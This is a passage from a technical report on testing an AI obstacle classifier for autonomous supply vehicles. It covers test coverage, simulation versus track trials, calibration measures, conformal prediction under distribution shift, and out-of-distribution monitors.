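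*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes a broader objection that test cases should occur in proportion to their frequency in use, which combinatorial plans ignore. This is a good reason not to estimate a failure rate from the nine runs, since a third of them take place in dust, a much larger share than in use. The objection is weaker when the runs are used to find failures, because runs that matched the fleet's normal use would include very few unseen obstacles.

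### Where the test cases come from

A list of missing combinations still has to become images, simulated scenes or drives. Each source of test cases has its own blind spots:

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Conditions held out on purpose** | How a model copes with a real condition absent from its training | Conditions nobody has recorded |
| **Graded image corruption** | The strength of blur, noise or darkness at which errors begin | Changes to the scene itself, such as dust settling on a boulder |
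| **New objects** | What the system does when none of its types fits | Objects nobody thought to bring |
| **Automated search** | Bad cases between the planned test points | How often they occur in use |
| **Simulation** | Rare or dangerous situations, as often as the team likes | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| **Live trials** | The whole system, including problems nobody planned for | Most rare events, because trials are short |

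In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving, then tested them in conditions deliberately left out of training: fog, rain, snow and darkness. They used a score called mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The detectors lost 50 to 63% of their clear-weather score at night, 19 to 35% in rain and 16 to 24% in snow. In fog they lost at most 3%, and three of the five did at least as well as in clear weather.

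The averages hide large differences between object types. At night, the score for cars fell by 22 to 34% and the score for trucks by 73 to 91%, though the truck figure is unreliable because the night images contained only 22 trucks. The clear and bad-weather images also came from different datasets, one recorded in the United States and the other in Switzerland, so some of the drop may come from differences in cameras and streets. The supply team should report results for each obstacle type, because a classifier that still recognizes bushes in dust may no longer recognize people.

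The supply team could run a similar test by training a copy of its classifier without the rain images and testing the copy in rain. This would show how well the training method handles weather that is missing from the training data. The result may not predict how the fielded classifier performs in dust, because that classifier was trained on rain images and dust may be harder than rain.

Corruption tests need fewer resources. A program blurs ordinary images, darkens them or adds noise in steps, while the correct labels stay the same. It can also imitate camera wear. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center describes a virtual lens, camera and classifier in which researchers damaged pixels, reduced the brightness, and halved or doubled the resolution. These simulated hardware changes affected the classifier's performance, so even a camera upgrade may create an unseen condition.

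If the team puts an object on the track that the classifier has no label for, such as a model goat, the testers should score the test by whether the vehicle stops or steers clear. They should also vary the goat's size and position, since a vehicle might avoid a standing goat but drive over one lying down.

### Searching between the test points

Tests at a few visibilities can miss a failure that occurs only between them. Suppose the team drives towards boulders at visibilities of 40, 60, 80 and 100 metres, and the classifier is right 88, 92, 95 and 97% of the time. A smooth curve through these points suggests about 90% at 50 metres. But between 47 and 52 metres, the dust might scatter the sunlight so that boulders lose their shadows and the classifier labels them all as bushes. Running each test 100 times instead of ten would make the team more confident in the curve without revealing the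 problem, because no test falls in that range.

The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems calls it a mistake to assume that the variation at the test points limits how wrong the curve can be between them. It warns that covering arrays may also be insufficient and suggests automating the search for failures. In some cases, engineers can also prove an upper limit on a model's error.

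The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems describes two kinds of search. An outlier search looks for results far from the rest, for instance by counting how many standard deviations each lies from the mean. A boundary search looks for places where the output changes quickly. The guidebook recommends both searches for covering a large test space and choosing where to test in the real world, provided the simulation is representative enough.

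The simplest boundary search repeatedly halves the distance between two points with different results. If the classifier reports "rock" at 60 metres and "bush" at 50, the team tests at 55, then halfway along whichever side contains the change. After five such tests, the team has located the change to within about 30 centimetres. But if the classifier is right at both 40 and 60 metres, the team can't start halving, and needs random tests in between or a search that follows drops in confidence. Outlier searches can miss common failures. If the vehicle hits boulders in half of all dusty runs, a collision is no longer an outlier.

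Searches can take thousands of simulated runs, so some researchers train a second model to predict which runs will fail. *DreamTest* (2026) did this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its predictor was the best method, or statistically tied with the best, on five sets of configurations unlike those it was trained on. But on one of those sets its AUC was 0.63 (random guessing scores 0.5). A search that relies heavily on such a predictor may therefore miss new failures.

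### From simulation to the track

Simulation lets a team test combinations of conditions that it could hardly stage outdoors. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested detection of a stop sign partly hidden by a tree in several kinds of extreme weather at once, and found that detection broke down severely. A team can learn whether a real vehicle would fail in the same way only by repeating some of its simulated tests on real ground.

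*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared simulated results with track tests. The researchers used a simulator to find scenarios involving a car and a pedestrian, sorted them into failures, marginal cases and safe cases, and then staged some of them on a test track. They ran two failure scenarios a total of eight times on the track, and five runs were unsafe. In one, the car braked, then kept inching forward while the pedestrian dummy hesitated, and finally hit it. One marginal scenario also led to an unsafe run, but none of the safe scenarios did.

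The simulator was thus fairly good at ranking scenarios by danger, although eight runs are too few to give a reliable rate. It was much worse at predicting distances. In one scenario that was safe in simulation, the car came within 5.85 metres of the pedestrian in the simulator but within 1.94 metres on the track. In another, the closest distance varied from 3 to 14 metres between runs. The supply vehicles have to stop at least 5 metres short of an obstacle, so a scenario like the first would pass in simulation and fail in a live test. The team should therefore use simulation to choose which live tests to run, and measure stopping distance in those tests.

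A team also needs to take some of the scenarios that passed in simulation and drive them on a real track. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small driverless car with its simulated version and found failures that appeared only in the real world. It recommends starting with the passed scenarios in which the model was least certain. This makes good use of limited track time, but a dust-coated boulder that the classifier labels "bush" with 0.96 confidence would come last. Adding a few randomly chosen passed scenarios would give that case some chance of being tested.

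More realistic simulations cost more, so *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining their results with those of cheaper ones. In a trial reported by the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, researchers tested a vehicle's vision system until their uncertainty about whether it met its requirements fell below a set level. Using only the most realistic simulation took ten tests and cost 4.34 units in total, while using a mix of simulations took 17 tests and cost 1.61. The method requires an estimate of how likely each simulation is to match reality, and if that estimate is too high, the team will stop testing too soon. Every test in this trial was simulated, so the saving for a program with live vehicles is still unknown.

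### Gradual or sudden decline

How closely a team must space its tests depends on how performance declines. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) argues that performance "falls off only gradually" as inputs become less like the training data. However, the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems states that for many machine learning methods, performance doesn't degrade smoothly at the edge of a well-defined envelope.

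Lohn altered 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, in ten ways at ten strengths, then used them to test five networks trained on unaltered images. As blur increased, accuracy fell in roughly a straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Lohn also cites results for a speech recognition program, which got 3 to 13% of words wrong in most tests of read speech, 8 to 23% with accented speakers and 22% with real background noise. People got 12% wrong in the same noise, so the program did worse than people but still got most words right.

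Some of Lohn's other curves fell more suddenly. Many small patches scattered over a picture did more harm than one large patch that hid about the same area. The five networks are also old, all from 2016 or earlier. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 models, including much newer ones, on six distortions designed to be absent from web images. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 people, but average accuracy dropped sharply as the distortions grew stronger.

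The guidebook bases its case on the brittleness of single outputs and presents no measured curves. Brittleness is compatible with the gradual decline in Lohn's curves, because those curves are averages. Suppose a classifier's label for each of 1,000 boulders switches from "rock" to "bush" at its own level of dust. If those levels are spread out, average accuracy will fall smoothly even though each label changes abruptly. The average may be useful to an insurer, but it doesn't show how abruptly the label can change for the boulder in front of a vehicle.

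More recent measurements show that averages don't always fall smoothly either. *Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026), which comes closest to Lohn's picture, measured how far the AUC of radio-interference detectors fell below its value on familiar data. As conditions worsened in four steps, the average gap grew from 0.002 to 0.010, 0.019 and 0.064, with the last step adding more than all the earlier ones together. Some detectors lost far more than others that had scored about as well on familiar data.

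A single model can also decline in both ways. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) tested a model that learns a numerical function from examples in its input. Its error was 0.229 on familiar data. The error rose progressively as the researchers increased the scale of the values the model had to predict, reaching 0.792 at ten times the original scale. When they instead moved the inputs outside their familiar range, the error reached 0.768 at only three times the original spread, then stayed close to the error from always predicting zero.

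A model's performance can drop as conditions change and later recover. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) followed a model that classified school yearbook portraits as male or female. It did about equally well on portraits from the 1930s to 1966, then much worse, and then partly recovered by 1996. The researchers think the drop was probably due to hairstyles, because around 1980 many male students wore their hair much as female students had around 1930, a period in the training data.

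All these comparisons assume that testers can measure how unfamiliar a condition is. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) show that such a measure may not predict how much a model's forecasts worsen. They tested two forecasting models on three traffic datasets, making three changes to each dataset, such as going from weekdays to weekends. For each change, they measured the distance between the old and new readings. In seven of the nine cases, the forecasts stayed as good or improved. In one dataset, switching to weekends raised the error by up to 29%, although it had the smallest distance of the three changes.

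The reason lies in how the models prepare their input. They rescale each stretch of readings by its own average and spread, make a forecast, and then reverse the rescaling. For such a model f, and any positive a and any b,

f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

If traffic halves everywhere, the forecast halves with it and the relative error stays the same, but the measured distance is large. A change in the daily pattern may barely affect the distance and still make the forecast inaccurate. A classifier that adjusts for brightness might work on a much darker picture but fail on a rock with a slightly different texture.

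On this evidence, Lohn is right about many averages, and the guidebook is right that testers shouldn't count on a smooth decline. The supply team should plot accuracy against visibility for each obstacle type and record the visibility at which each boulder's label first changes. Before doing so, it should check that lower visibility makes the task harder. *INCONVENIENT* (2026) checked several methods meant to make test data harder, and at least one had no consistent effect.

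The team should also keep testing after the first bad result. *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) studied how models read increasingly degraded medical images. It defines a breaking threshold as the first level of degradation at which the share of confident, correct answers falls to what a model could score by always giving the same answer. With equal numbers of the four obstacle types, that score is 25%. The threshold marks only the first such drop, and accuracy may rise again at higher levels. It is also far too lenient as a safety limit, because a classifier that confuses people with bushes a tenth of the time is already dangerous.

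### How these tests go wrong

A test case can stop being unseen without anyone noticing. For years, researchers tested image models on ImageNet-C, a set of pictures with added blur, noise, weather effects and digital damage. Li and colleagues found pictures with similar flaws in the huge web collections that newer models train on. A model may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it has learned those particular flaws, which would be little evidence that it can handle others, such as dust.

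In Li and colleagues' tests, one large model recognized 99.8% of undistorted pictures but only 24.6% of pictures with pieces of other images stuck over them. After training on other pictures with the same distortion, it recognized 67.4% of the distorted pictures. The researchers did this to show that the task was possible, but a developer could cause the same jump by accidentally training on the test distortion, and the new score would not measure how well the model handles the next unfamiliar distortion.

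This can easily happen to the supply team. It films three dust runs, finds failures and sends the recordings to the developers, who add them to the training data. The next classifier passes the same tests. It has improved on those storms, but the team needs new storms to find out how well it performs in dust generally. The team should set aside whole storms for testing rather than random frames, because neighbouring frames show the same boulder in the same light. The Pentagon's requirement for out-of-distribution samples doesn't solve this problem, because a sample can stop being out-of-distribution each time the developers retrain the classifier.

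Synthetic data can misrepresent the conditions they are meant to imitate. A program that adds dust to clear photographs might apply an even brown tint, while real dust hides distant objects more than near ones and settles on the boulders. The classifier might handle the tinted photographs well but fail in a real storm, or it might fail on the photographs because of some trace of the editing that no real storm contains. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) warns that when a simulation stops corresponding to reality, its results are artefacts of the simulation.

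The team can check the program in two ways. First, it can run its images through the program with the dust set to zero. If accuracy falls, the editing itself is causing errors. Second, it can photograph the same boulders in clear air and in a real storm, add artificial dust to the clear pictures, and compare the classifier's answers for each boulder in the real and artificial versions. Overall accuracy could be similar even if the classifier makes its mistakes on different boulders.

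The hardest problem to fix is that testers can only plan for unusual conditions they can imagine. The coverage table has a row for dust, but it may have none for a boulder under a tarpaulin or a camera lens smeared by an insect, because nobody thought of them. Testers can find some missing factors by asking drivers and mechanics what odd things they have seen. They can also sort field recordings by appearance, as Cody and colleagues did with digits, and look at the regions with few or no training images. Most people would not expect the distortions that Li and colleagues invented, but these include scenes a supply vehicle will never encounter, such as a world made of bent vertical lines.

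Live trials can reveal problems that testers didn't have to imagine in advance, but they do so slowly. The 50 vehicles meet 20 obstacles a week in unseen conditions, so ten of them would meet about 16 in a four-week trial. If the trial runs at one site in a single month, many of those 16 may come from the same dust storm. Spreading the same number of vehicle-weeks over several sites and seasons would expose the fleet to more kinds of conditions. The vehicles should also record everything their cameras see, including obstacles they handled without trouble, because a vehicle may label a boulder "bush" and miss it only because the boulder lies just outside its path.

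## Checking whether the AI subsystem's confidence can be trusted

Each time a vehicle approaches a boulder in a dust test, the classifier reports a type and a confidence. The team can compare the reported type with the true one and count the mistakes. But the planner also acts on the confidence, slowing the vehicle when confidence in the leading type is under 0.80, so the team also has to check that the confidence matches the real chance of being right. *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (Turri, Dzombak and colleagues, 2022) observes that accuracy is fairly easy to verify but that confidence scores often go unverified.

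### Where the number comes from

An image classifier first computes a raw score z for each type. It then turns the raw scores into confidences with a formula called softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With raw scores of 4 for rock, 1 for bush, 0.5 for vehicle and 0 for person, the confidence in "rock" is 0.91. The four confidences add up to 1, as probabilities do, but only because the formula divides by the total. If dust lowered all four raw scores by 3, the classifier would still report 0.91, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. If a developer doubled every raw score, the ranking would stay the same but the confidence in "rock" would rise to 0.996.

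This formula does not guarantee that a model reporting 0.91 is right 91% of the time. Training rewards high confidence in the correct type, but only on the training images, and a model can fit those images too closely. For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call softmax outputs a "heuristic" notion of uncertainty. Language models can also state their confidence in words, and those statements need separate tests.

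Engineers commonly estimate confidence in two other ways. They can train several models separately, as an ensemble, and measure how much their answers differ. They can also average the models' softmax outputs. The second method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through one model many times, switching off random parts of the network on each run, and measures how much the answers vary. It works on many existing models without retraining. Both methods can give consistent answers that are wrong.

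Low uncertainty in one part of a system is also weak evidence about another part. *An Exploratory Study of AI System Risk Assessment* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested four complete systems, for driving, object tracking, speech recognition and dialogue, on corrupted inputs. When one module's uncertainty changed, another module's did not always change with it. If the fleet's planner produced its own confidence estimate, the team would have to check it separately.

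### The gap between confidence and accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if the confidence it reports for a set of results equals the share of those results that are right. Suppose the supply team collects 200 results reported at 0.9 in familiar conditions, and 180 of them (90%) are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0. If 150 of 200 results reported at 0.9 in dust (75%) are right, the gap is 0.15 and the classifier is overconfident in dust.

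If the team set the planner's confidence limit of 0.80 using results from familiar conditions, it expected the planner to act only on results that were at least 80% likely to be right. In dust, a result with a confidence of 0.9 passes the limit but is only 75% likely to be right, so the limit is wrong for dust even though the planner applies it correctly.

The team needs enough results to distinguish such a gap from chance. If it had only 20 results from dust and 15 were right, the gap would again be 0.15, but a perfectly calibrated classifier would get 15 or fewer right about 4% of the time. At 20 obstacles a week in unseen conditions, the fleet would need at least ten weeks of normal driving to collect 200 results in dust at 0.9 confidence.

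Classifiers report many different confidences. The usual summary, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N results into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × |accᵢ − confᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of results in bin i, accᵢ is the share that are correct, and confᵢ is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

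The figure depends on how the team draws the bins, and it is unreliable on small test sets. It doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so the team should also report mean confidence minus mean accuracy, which is positive when the subsystem is overconfident on average.

A classifier can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that always returning the overall class frequencies gives perfectly calibrated but uninformative predictions. If 60% of the obstacles the fleet encountered were bushes, a program that ignored the camera and always reported "bush" with 0.60 confidence would have an ECE of 0.

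ECE can also stay low while a detector gets much worse at finding objects. Mahin and colleagues measured the calibration of the five detectors they had trained on clear days. The smallest, YOLOv8n, had an ECE of 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night, but it found 45% of the people in the clear test images and 25% of those in the night images. A missed person has no confidence score, so ECE leaves the misses out. Two other detectors were badly calibrated even in clear weather, and their calibration got worse in all four unseen conditions. The ECE of one of them, DETR, rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night.

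*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar lesson from two earlier studies. In one, most of a detector's errors in unfamiliar surroundings were missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. Both studies set their thresholds once, on familiar data, so those thresholds could not guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. A team testing a detector should therefore report the share of objects missed alongside the expected calibration error (ECE).

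### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins and penalises uninformative answers. For each result, it adds up the squared differences between the confidence in each type and the truth, which is 1 for the correct type and 0 for the others:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

A perfect Brier score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. The classifier's output for the brown shape in the dust storm (rock 0.36, bush 0.33, vehicle 0.31) scores 0.61 if the shape was a rock. The boulder that the classifier labelled "bush, 0.96" scores 1.84 if the remaining 0.04 was on "rock", which is three times as high. Some researchers, including Ovadia and colleagues, also divide by the number of types, which would make the worst possible score for the fleet 0.5. A requirement that limits the Brier score should therefore include the formula.

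The score combines accuracy and calibration, and a team can misread it if it doesn't separate them. The separation is easy if the team scores only whether the reported type was right and every result has the same confidence c. With accuracy a,

Brier = a(1 − a) + (c − a)²

The 200 familiar results score 0.09 + 0 = 0.09. The 200 dust results score 0.1875 + 0.0225 = 0.21. About 0.10 of the 0.12 increase comes from lower accuracy and 0.02 from overconfidence. The team could remove that 0.02 by correcting the confidence for the dust results from 0.9 to 0.75, but the classifier would still be wrong on a quarter of them.

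### The risk-coverage curve

The planner doesn't have to act on every result. It can set doubtful ones aside by slowing down and looking again, which helps only if the doubtful results are the ones most likely to be wrong. To check this, the team sorts the results from most to least confident and tries every possible cut-off. For each, it calculates two numbers:

coverage = results kept / all results

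risk = wrong results kept / results kept

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the results the team keeps (risk) against the share of results it keeps (coverage). If confidence is informative, risk falls as the team sets aside more of the least confident results. The 200 dust results would give a flat line because they all have a confidence of 0.9. The team can't use confidence to choose which ones to set aside, so about a quarter of the rest will still be wrong.

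*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives an example of a useful curve in familiar conditions. A small image classifier misclassified 7.08% of 10,000 test pictures. Setting aside the 15% of pictures on which its confidence was most spread out across classes reduced the error rate to 2.05%.

*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) adds a second measure, generalised risk, which is the number of wrong results kept divided by the number of all results, kept or not. In Gogulapati's case it is 1.74%. The fleet's team would use the first measure, which divides by kept results only, to judge a single decision to drive on, and generalised risk to estimate how many mistakes get past the planner in a week.

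Many papers summarise the whole curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. This is convenient for comparing classifiers, but a vehicle works at one point on the curve. If the mission allows the vehicle to slow down for at most 10% of obstacles, the team needs the risk at 90% coverage. The team may also want to count some mistakes more heavily than others, which the definition in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) allows. For the fleet, labelling a rock as a bush is far worse than the reverse, because only the first mistake sends the vehicle into the obstacle.

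The cut-off that looks best on the curve may do so only by chance. To guard against this, Gogulapati lists the candidate cut-offs before looking at the labels of a separate calibration set, then calculates an upper limit on the true error rate for each. The method picks the cut-off that keeps the most results among those whose limit is below the target. The limits have to be stricter when the team tests more candidates. A team testing a single candidate needs 59 accepted results without a mistake to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. For the 315 candidates that Gogulapati tested together, it would need 171. The guarantee covers only further images from the same source as the calibration set.

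### How confidence changes in unseen conditions

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of methods for estimating a model's confidence in unfamiliar conditions. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths, and also tested models for text and for predicting clicks on advertisements. Accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the distortion increased, and good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over to unfamiliar data.

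One of the methods was temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every raw score by a number T before applying softmax. Developers choose T on familiar data, and a T above 1 lowers the confidence without changing the reported type. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and under slight distortion, but much less well as the distortion grew. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score than no correction. Choosing T on familiar data can leave errors in new conditions uncorrected. For example, the fleet's classifier has no gap at 0.9 confidence in familiar conditions, so the team would find nothing to correct there, and the gap of 0.15 in dust would remain.

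Ensembles did best on most of the tests, and five models gave most of the benefit of a much larger group.

Distorted photographs only approximate real changes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) covers real changes, using 420 models trained for eight tasks and tested on images from other hospitals, scanners and places. Ensembles again improved calibration. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were better calibrated than models trained from scratch.

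Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction for single models was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the data for choosing T. They labelled each texture picture as equally likely to belong to every class, and used about one for every ten ordinary pictures. This improved calibration in the new conditions across all eight datasets, but made it worse in familiar conditions on several. For the supply vehicles, that could mean more needless slowing on clear days. The texture pictures also often made ensembles worse, so they recommend correcting each member on ordinary data and then averaging.

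In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found much larger failures. They trained a simple final layer on each of 16 image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) to classify satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels.

| Condition | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean images** | 0.84 | About 0.04 on average |
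| **Motion blur, level 3** | 0.66 | Below 0.2 for 13 of the 16 |
| **Cloud, level 3** | 0.34 | Above 0.2 for 15 of the 16 |
| **Cloud, level 5** | 0.15 | 0.32 to 0.82 |

At level 5 the cloud covers the whole picture, so low accuracy is expected, but the models stayed confident. Nearly all the gaps between confidence and accuracy were due to overconfidence. Setting aside the least confident 10% of results helped on clean images but eventually stopped helping, and for a few models it slightly reduced accuracy. A planner that relied on low confidence to catch mistakes would have caught few of them.

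With cloud at level 3, temperature scaling barely changed the average ECE of the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. A second correction, using a Gaussian process as the final layer, roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. A buyer also could not have picked the safest model from results on clean images. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 models by calibration on clean images and again under level 3 cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

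Ensembles worked well in the other two studies, but here they helped only in part and sometimes made things worse. This is probably because the five members of Lehmann and colleagues' ensembles shared one encoder and differed only in the final layer, so if the encoder lost the signs of cloud, all five members missed them. By contrast, Ovadia and colleagues trained whole networks separately, and Roschewitz and colleagues combined three separately trained models. A supplier who offers "an ensemble" should therefore have to state which parts of the network the members share.

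Heavy artificial cloud is also a harsher change than a new scanner, and Lehmann and colleagues never retrained the encoders, so their figures don't show how dust will affect the fleet's classifier. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors in new surroundings, notes that a detector's confidence can be too high or too low, depending on the class, the object's size and the region. It adds that recalibration is difficult without labelled examples from those surroundings.

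### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of candidates that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier, however poor its confidences are. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the simplest version, which the supply team could carry out as follows:

1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training. The team uses 500.
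2. For each image, calculate a score of 1 minus the confidence in the correct type. A high score means a bad mistake.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of missing the truth. With α = 0.1, that is the 451st of 500. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new image, return every type with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

The boulder at noon (rock 0.97) gives the set {rock}. The half-hidden object at dusk (rock 0.48, bush 0.45) gives {rock, bush}, and the brown shape in the dust storm gives {rock, bush, vehicle}. The set grows as the classifier becomes less sure, and the planner can prepare for every type in it.

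The guarantee holds because, if a new image comes from the same source as the 500, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 positions when the scores are ranked. The chance that it is among the lowest 451 is 451/501, or just over 90%, and in those cases the set contains the correct answer. The rate varies a little with the images in the calibration set. With 1,000 images it is typically between 88% and 92%, and Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 enough for most purposes.

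An image taken in dust doesn't come from the same source, so the argument no longer applies. The dust-coated boulder gives the set {bush}, which looks as definite as the set at noon but is wrong. For any result reported at 0.9, the other types share only 0.1, so none can reach 0.30 and the set contains only the reported type. The sets for the 200 dust results therefore contain the true type 75% of the time instead of 90%.

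Including dusty images in the calibration data in their natural proportion doesn't solve this, because the guarantee is an average over all obstacles. If 2% of obstacles are in unseen conditions, the sets could miss the truth for all of them and still reach 90% overall by containing it for 91.8% of the familiar obstacles.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a COVID-19 case study using tabular data, tested prediction sets meant to contain the truth 90% of the time. They did so between 83.6% and 99.9% of the time on familiar data, but between 12% and 100% of the time on later test data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in the mix of image types is enough to break the guarantee, even if the images of each type look the same. Moving the fleet from scrubland to a rocky valley could break it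 in this way.

### Repairs for conformal prediction

The most dependable fix is to calibrate separately for each condition. Angelopoulos and Bates show that this restores the guarantee within each condition, provided the system can identify which one a new image belongs to. The fleet measures visibility, so it could use one cut-off in clear air and another in dust. But the team would need perhaps 1,000 labelled images from dust, and separate calibration doesn't help with conditions nobody has anticipated.

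Another repair gives more weight to the calibration images that resemble those in the new condition. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how a changed mix of easy and hard conditions makes the prediction sets omit the correct answer too often or include more candidates than necessary. Weighting suits that kind of change, such as when a fleet whose calibration images include a few dusty ones moves to a dustier region. If the calibration set has no dusty images, weighting cannot correct for the dust.

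Some newer methods use unlabelled images from the new condition, which are much easier to collect than labelled ones. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, note that most earlier fixes required some advance knowledge of the change, and show how to use unlabelled data to estimate the loss of coverage. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, label the new images with the classifier's own answers, randomising some of the labels where the classifier is unsure. This reduced the loss of coverage on three standard image collections, but made the prediction sets larger. The approach is weakest against confident mistakes, which the fleet most needs to catch. If the classifier is 96% sure that a boulder is a bush, it will label the image "bush", and the calibration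 will count that answer as correct.

Another method adjusts the size of the sets as the correct answers for earlier cases become known. In the COVID-19 study it restored the average rate, but the sets became much less informative. A set that always contains all four of the fleet's types is never wrong about a known type, but a planner that receives it will stop at every bush. Anyone claiming that a repair works should therefore report the average size of the sets as well as how often they contain the truth.

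On this evidence, conformal prediction is a good way to set limits for conditions the team has sampled, but its coverage percentage shouldn't be used in a safety argument about other conditions.

### A procedure for the team

The team should choose its measure according to what the planner does with the number:

| What the planner does | What to measure |
|---|---|
| **Compares the leading type's confidence with a limit** | The gap between confidence and accuracy near that limit, with its sign |
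| **Sets doubtful results aside** | Risk at the coverage the mission can afford |
| **Reacts to a type that isn't in the lead** | Calibration of each type separately, and the Brier score |
| **Receives a set of candidates** | How often the set contains the truth, and its average size |

The third row is easy to overlook because ECE in its usual form checks only the leading type, while the fleet's planner has to stop whenever "person" reaches 0.10, even if "bush" is far ahead. The team should gather all results in which "person" was between 0.05 and 0.10 and calculate what percentage of those obstacles were people. If 30% were, the limit of 0.10 is too high, and a low ECE wouldn't reveal this.

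Next, the team freezes the classifier and divides the labelled images into two parts. It uses one part to fit corrections and choose limits, and the other to measure the result once. Both parts need images from every condition in the test plan, and all images from the same storm must again stay in the same part. If the team retrains the classifier or changes the camera, it has to repeat the measurements, because the corrections were fitted to the old classifier and camera.

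It then calculates every measure separately for each condition, with the number of results beside it. A condition with too few results counts as untested, even if the gap happens to be small. An overall figure is no substitute. Suppose the team has 10,000 results at 0.9 in the fleet's natural mix, with dust as the only unseen condition:

| Condition | Results at 0.9 | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
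| **Familiar** | 9,800 | 8,820 | 0 |
| **Dust** | 200 | 150 | 0.15 |
| **All** | 10,000 | 8,970 | 0.003 |

A gap of 0.003 would satisfy almost any requirement, and adding more results in the same proportions would only make it look more certain.

The dust row can include a type with a larger gap, so the team should also split it by reported type. If 140 of the 200 results were "rock" and 119 of those were right, the accuracy for "rock" is 0.85, only 0.05 below the stated confidence of 0.9. If the other 60 were "bush", only 31 of them were right. The planner drives through bushes, so in the remaining 29 cases it would have driven into something else.

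## Checking the monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs

The planner can't separate the 29 wrong "bush" results in dust from the 31 right ones, because all 60 have the same type and confidence. A monitor can help even if it can't separate them either. When it flags an image as unfamiliar, the fleet's requirements are that the vehicle must slow to 5 metres per second and treat "bush" as "rock", so it steers round the object in all 60 cases. This works only if the monitor flags images taken in dust and rarely flags those taken in clear air, so the team has to test both.

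### How a monitor decides

Most monitors calculate a number for each input and raise an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. The monitors that need the least computation take this number from the classifier's own output, such as by flagging any image whose highest confidence is below a limit. *Out of Distribution Detection*, a post from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls such methods practical because they work with existing models, but somewhat heuristic.

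The raw scores can be more informative than the confidence computed from them. In the earlier softmax example, lowering all four raw scores by 3 leaves the confidence unchanged but reduces the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw scores, from 4.1 to 1.1. A monitor that uses the energy score might therefore detect dust that doesn't affect the confidence.

Other monitors measure distance from the training data. They use the classifier's internal features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a common version, the Mahalanobis distance:

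d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the new image's features, μ_c is the average features of training images of type c, and Σ describes how the features vary in training. Dividing by that variation gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images hardly differ. The result is the distance to the nearest type. A simpler method draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags any image whose features fall outside them.

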